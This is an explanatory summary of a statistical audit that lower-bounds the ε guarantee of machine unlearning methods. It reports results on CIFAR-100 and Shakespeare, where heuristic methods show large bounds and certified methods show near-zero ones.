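If unlearning worked perfectly, an auditor could only guess at random whether a model had unlearned the data or never used it. A success rate above chance gives a lower bound on ε, the parameter that limits how different these two models may be.

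The simplest version has two batches, A and B, and uses only one of them in each run. With δ = 0, the guarantee requires the probability of any outcome after unlearning A to be within a factor of e^ε of its probability for a model that used neither batch. The same is true for B, so the two unlearned models are within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other. The auditor can then guess correctly with a probability of at most

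e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε))

For ε = 0.5, an auditor can be right at most 73% of the time in the long run. An auditor who is right 90% of the time in the long run has shown that ε is at least ln(9)/2 ≈ 1.1.

With a finite number of runs, the reported bound must allow for lucky guesses. Even if the auditor guesses correctly in all of 100 runs, the two-batch test shows with 95% confidence only that ε is at least 1.75. Using more batches raises the highest bound the test can report because there are more combinations to distinguish, but each batch is then smaller and affects the model less.

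The auditor in this test knows the initial parameters and the data order, and can repeat the whole process to learn how the scores of used and unused records differ. For heuristic methods, which have no formal guarantee for neural networks, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 50 runs for this calibration and 10 for the test itself. An outsider with access only to the released model could not calibrate the test this way.

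The tests used an image network on CIFAR-100 and a small language model on Shakespeare's plays. In one version of the image test, the candidate records were a random 10% of the training images. In the other, the candidates came from largely different classes than the retained images. The table gives the lower bounds on ε for three of the heuristic methods.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, different classes | Shakespeare |
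|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Raising the loss on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Newton-style update with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

The bounds on ε for heuristic methods often exceeded 50 to 60 on the images. Even an ε of 5 guarantees very little, so values this high provide no meaningful guarantee. The Newton-style update has a certificate for convex losses, but the image network's loss is not convex. The update's bound of 142.5 on that network is direct evidence that the certificate does not carry over.

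The two certified methods, Rewind-to-Delete and model clipping (the noisy training method from Koloskova and colleagues), had very small bounds. Model clipping's bound was about zero even at a certified ε of 100,000. Neither result contradicts its method's guarantee.

A small bound doesn't prove that unlearning worked, because a better auditor might guess more accurately. One heuristic method alternates between lowering the loss on retained data and raising it on deleted data. On CIFAR-100 with different classes, its bound was 0, 18 or 66 depending on how often it alternated, and the bound of 0 doesn't certify that unlearning worked at that setting.

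The design of the test also affects the bounds. For the certified methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used six batches of 750 images, because the noise hides the effect of smaller batches. By their formula, 100 perfect guesses in this design would give a bound of about 3.2. For the heuristic methods on CIFAR-100, they used 4,500 batches of one image each, which allows much higher bounds. Model clipping's bound of about zero is still well below the maximum of 3.2, but the gap between 0 and 80 partly reflects the different designs.

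The audit was also tested on two simple convex problems, where the certified ε should be closer to the true one, to find out how much it underestimates ε. With a certified ε of 5, the best lower bounds were about 1.5 and 0.3. The true value may lie anywhere between the lower bound and the certified value, so the audit is much better at exposing a bad procedure than at confirming that one works.

The main theorem covers only δ = 0, although most practical certificates allow a small positive δ. Normally distributed noise, for example, does not satisfy the guarantee for any finite ε at δ = 0, because the probability ratio can be unlimited for extremely rare outcomes. A large bound therefore disproves only the guarantee with δ = 0, and formally testing the usual version would require extending the theorem.
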